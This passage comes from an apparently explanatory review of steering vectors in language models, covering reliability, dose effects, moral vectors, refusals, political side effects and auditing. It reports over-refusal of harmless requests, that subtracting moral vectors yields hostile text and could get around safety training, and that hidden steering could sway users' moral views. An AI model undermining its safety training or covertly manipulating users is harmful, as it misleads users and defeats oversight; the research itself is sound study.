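The mean difference minimises the average error, but Im and Li note that it may still fit an individual input poorly. The fit depends on how much the contrast pairs differ from one another.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 datasets of the same kind, again with Llama 2, measuring the cosine between each pair's difference and the resulting vector. In the toy example with the two dilemmas, the differences were (2, −2, 0) and (4, −2, 0), with mean (3, −2, 0). Their cosines with the mean are 0.98 and 0.99, so one vector suits both dilemmas. If the differences were (3, −1, 0) and (−1, 3, 0), the mean would be (1, 1, 0) and both cosines would be 0.45. The mean would suit neither dilemma, because each would need a different edit.

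Higher agreement between the pairs predicted more reliable steering. So did a clearer separation between the activations of wanted and unwanted answers along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Contrast pairs for ethical theories may be especially prone to low agreement. In one dilemma, Kantian reasoning can mean asking whether everyone could follow a principle, and in another, whether someone is being used. A model might represent these questions differently. But high agreement wouldn't show that a vector is specific to its theory, because a request for moral reasoning shared by all the pairs would also make them agree.

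Braun also compared seven types of training prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Rewriting the training prompts may therefore not help much when a behaviour is hard to steer.

### Stronger steering and worse text

Steering can also make a model's writing incoherent, which multiple-choice tests miss because each answer is a single letter. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, each built from 100 pairs of texts.

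Steering changed the first three properties in every model family. The table shows the average sentiment of news summaries from the smallest Llama, where positive numbers mean a more positive tone.

| | Toward negative | Neutral | Toward positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Steering, dose of 1 in either direction | −0.30 | | 0.20 |
| Steering, dose of 2 in either direction | −0.55 | | 0.79 |

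A steering dose of 1 had about the same effect as an instruction, and a dose of 2 had a much larger one. Above 2, the text deteriorated. The models first invented facts that fitted the requested property, especially when the researchers steered sentiment, and at still higher doses they repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models tolerated more steering. Prompting barely affected text quality, and in the larger models it controlled the text about as well as steering did.

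The invented facts would be a serious problem in moral advice. Suppose someone steers a model toward utilitarianism and asks about the murderer at the door. If the model adds that the murderer plans to kill five more people, its answer contains more utilitarian reasoning but addresses a different case. A scorer who looks only at the reasons would count this as a success. Xu and Sun avoided this mistake by scoring factual accuracy separately.

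The best compromise was a prompt combined with moderate steering. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a dose of 0.5 with a matching prompt changed sentiment about as much as a dose of 1.5 without one. Toxicity was the hardest property to change, presumably because of safety training. Without a prompt, the toxicity vector worked only at doses that badly damaged the text.

Prompting also did better than steering on *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can bring a given concept into a model's answers. Sparse autoencoders scored particularly badly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the sparse autoencoder result. When they used labelled data to choose and name the features, sparse autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common kind of adapter. The choice of features may therefore explain much of their poor performance on *AxBench*, but this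 doesn't overturn the result for prompting.

### Why a small increase in dose can have a large effect

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for the odds that a model acts on a concept, such as a persona. The formula covers both steering and examples in the prompt. If the probability is 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

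Bayes's rule multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

new log-odds = starting log-odds + log [P(examples | concept) / P(examples | no concept)]

The researchers use γNᵏ to represent the evidence that N examples in the prompt add, where γ and k are constants and k is below 1. They use this instead of an amount proportional to N because earlier research found that each further example adds less than the one before.

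Steering enters through the starting odds. Suppose the model's log-odds for the concept rise in proportion to v·h, where v is the steering vector and h is the state. Adding αv changes v·h to v·h + α(v·v). The increase depends on the dose but not on the prompt, so steering raises the log-odds by a fixed amount per unit of dose, written a. The full formula is

L = b + aα + γNᵏ

where b is the log-odds without steering or examples. The probability of acting on the concept is σ(L).

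The invented values b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and k = 0.5 illustrate this. With 16 examples and a dose of 1, L is −6 + 2 + 4 = 0 and the probability is 50%. The table shows other combinations.

| Dose | No examples | 16 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | below 0.1% | 2% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 50% | 98% | above 99.9% |

Each step down a column adds 2 to the log-odds. In the first column, the step from 0 to 1 barely changes the probability, while the step from 2 to 3 adds 38 percentage points. The later step has a larger effect because the same change in log-odds moves a probability more when it is near 50%, not because anything special happens inside the model at the higher dose.

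The formula also gives the number of examples at which the probability reaches 50%:

N* = [−(b + aα)/γ]^(1/k)

In this case it is 36 examples without steering, 16 at a dose of 1 and 4 at a dose of 2.

The researchers tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about five personas that models rarely adopt, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. As examples, they used up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would. They fitted the four constants to the results at most of the doses and predicted the results at the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average, and the predicted and measured values of N* correlated at 0.97. The formula predicted the probabilities about as well in two other small models and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The correlation fell to 0.87 for personas that the model adopts more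 readily.

The fit is very good, but most of the predicted doses lay between doses used in the fitting, which makes prediction easier. The formula also works only within a limited range, which for moral nihilism was −1.5 to 1.5. At much larger doses, the answers approached 50% even after many examples, as one would expect if the model no longer processed the question properly. Steering had no clear effect in one further model, Phi-4-mini.

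Tan and colleagues found that vectors changed the log-odds by amounts that varied widely from question to question and were often negative. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, which implies that a vector raises the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many questions, and an average can follow a smooth curve even if some of the questions move in the opposite direction. The formula is therefore safer for predicting a model's overall behaviour than its answer to one person.

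The main lesson for ethical steering is that a dose has no fixed effect on behaviour. In the invented example, a model steered with a dose of 2 acts on the concept 12% of the time without examples, and 88% of the time after 16 answers of the same kind in one conversation. A different starting value b may also partly explain why a dose chosen in chat is often wrong for an agent.

Bigelow and colleagues compared a concept only with its absence. Kantianism is not the absence of utilitarianism, so their formula doesn't predict what happens to one theory when a vector strengthens the other. A vector that strengthened both could still fit the formula.

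### Effects on refusals

In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied whether moral vectors also change how a model handles dangerous requests. For each of five moral foundations, they built a vector in Llama 3.1 from pairs of sentences that begin the same way, with one ending in a virtue and the other in a vice. In one pair about an animal shelter, someone either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals.

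Each vector therefore contrasts good conduct with bad, and probably represents some general goodness as well as its own moral foundation. The researchers' probe results support this, since the fairness and loyalty vectors also raised the probe's score for respecting authority, and all five vectors lowered its score for degradation, the vice opposed to sanctity.

A model with safety training may still comply with a harmful request, or refuse a harmless one that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Adding one moral vector at a fixed strength reduced both kinds of mistake, but only modestly. The researchers suggest that moral concerns sometimes conflict. In their example, an elderly woman's son kills the scammer who stole her savings. A loyalty vector might make the model approve of the killing, while a care vector should make it disapprove.

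They therefore let a probe set the dose for each foundation f separately:

dose = λ · max(0, P − 0.2)

Here P is the probe's estimated probability that the text expresses the vice opposed to f, and λ sets the overall strength. If P is 0.5 for cruelty and 0.1 for the other vices, the program adds only the care vector, at a strength of 0.3λ. This method reduced both kinds of mistake more than adding a fixed vector did.

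Wrongful refusals fell, so the vectors can't have worked only by making the model more cautious. The formula adds nothing unless the probe detects a vice, so the probe must have detected one in the harmless questions that the model stopped refusing. Such errors are plausible, since even at its best layer the probe chose the right category out of ten only 65.6% of the time. They seem to have helped on these questions, but they may not help elsewhere.

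Subtracting the vectors made the model's text selfish or hostile, and Hu and colleagues warn that people could use this to get around safety training. Steering can also weaken safety by accident. According to a research summary from MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, removing one direction from a steering vector restores most of the lost safety while keeping the intended effect.

### Effects on political answers

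A vector for an ethical theory might also change a model's political views, since arguments about taxes or punishment often appeal to welfare or duty. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (ICML 2026), Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues tested emotion vectors for political effects using the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that German voters use to compare their views on policy statements with the parties' positions.

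The audit covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but two of them were nearly useless for detecting political effects. Qwen-2.5 gave fixed answers to 89% of the statements and Gemma 2 to 95%. If a vector didn't change those answers, that would be weak evidence that it has no political effect, because these models' answers to the questionnaire vary so little anyway.

Mistral-7B's answers varied more. Vectors for positive emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left, and vectors for negative emotions moved them to the right. But the ranking of parties by how closely they matched its answers stayed much the same in all 84 steered conditions, so an audit based only on the best-matching party would have missed the effect.

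The researchers then built a vector from the contrast between deontological and consequentialist reasoning. In Mistral, it changed answers to moral scenarios in the predicted direction, and the size of the change closely followed the steering strength. It did not change answers on either of the two political tests. In Gemma, the same kind of vector had no detectable effect on the moral scenarios. The Mistral result is encouraging because the vector changed moral answers without changing political ones, but one model is not much to generalise from.

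Prompts can have a different result. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), researchers gave models a moral profile and then asked for their opinions on the statements in the Political Compass test. A utilitarian profile moved almost all the models toward the economic right and more authoritarian positions. A deontological profile had weaker and less consistent effects.

The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't show that vectors have fewer political side effects than prompts. A prompt that describes a utilitarian may bring in political views associated with that word in the training text. The Mistral vector may not have carried those associations, or it may have been too weak to affect the political answers.

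### Influence that doesn't appear in the prompt

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), whom Xu and Sun cite, found that ChatGPT's moral advice influenced users' judgments even though the advice was inconsistent. Xu and Sun point out that someone could use steering to influence users' moral views without leaving any sign in the prompt.

A steering vector is harder to inspect than a system prompt. An auditor who obtains a system prompt can read that it tells the model to favour one ethical theory, but a vector is a list of thousands of numbers, and its name may be a poor guide to its effects. Other methods can also hide influence, since companies often keep their system prompts from users and retraining a model leaves nothing in the prompt. Unlike a retrained model, though, a steered one can switch between moral outlooks from one message to the next, so an operator could apply a vector only to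 certain users or topics.

Companies could publish their steering vectors, along with the layers and strengths they use and their test results. Anyone with access to the model could then ask it the same questions with and without the vector, add the vector for a rival theory, and check whether refusals and political answers change too. Xu and Sun argue that their comparison of rival vectors makes hidden influence easier to detect. A published vector could be easier to audit than retraining, since an auditor can remove it and see what changes.

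Publishing the vector and its dose would help only if the company used both as published. If a probe sets the dose for each message, as in Hu and colleagues' method, the auditor would also need the probe. The tests would have to include long conversations, since a dose that has little effect on the first answer may have a much larger effect after several similar answers. Someone who sees only the model's answers can't add or remove the vector. They could ask the same moral questions from many accounts and look for consistent differences, but they couldn't tell whether steering, a hidden prompt or a different model had caused those differences.
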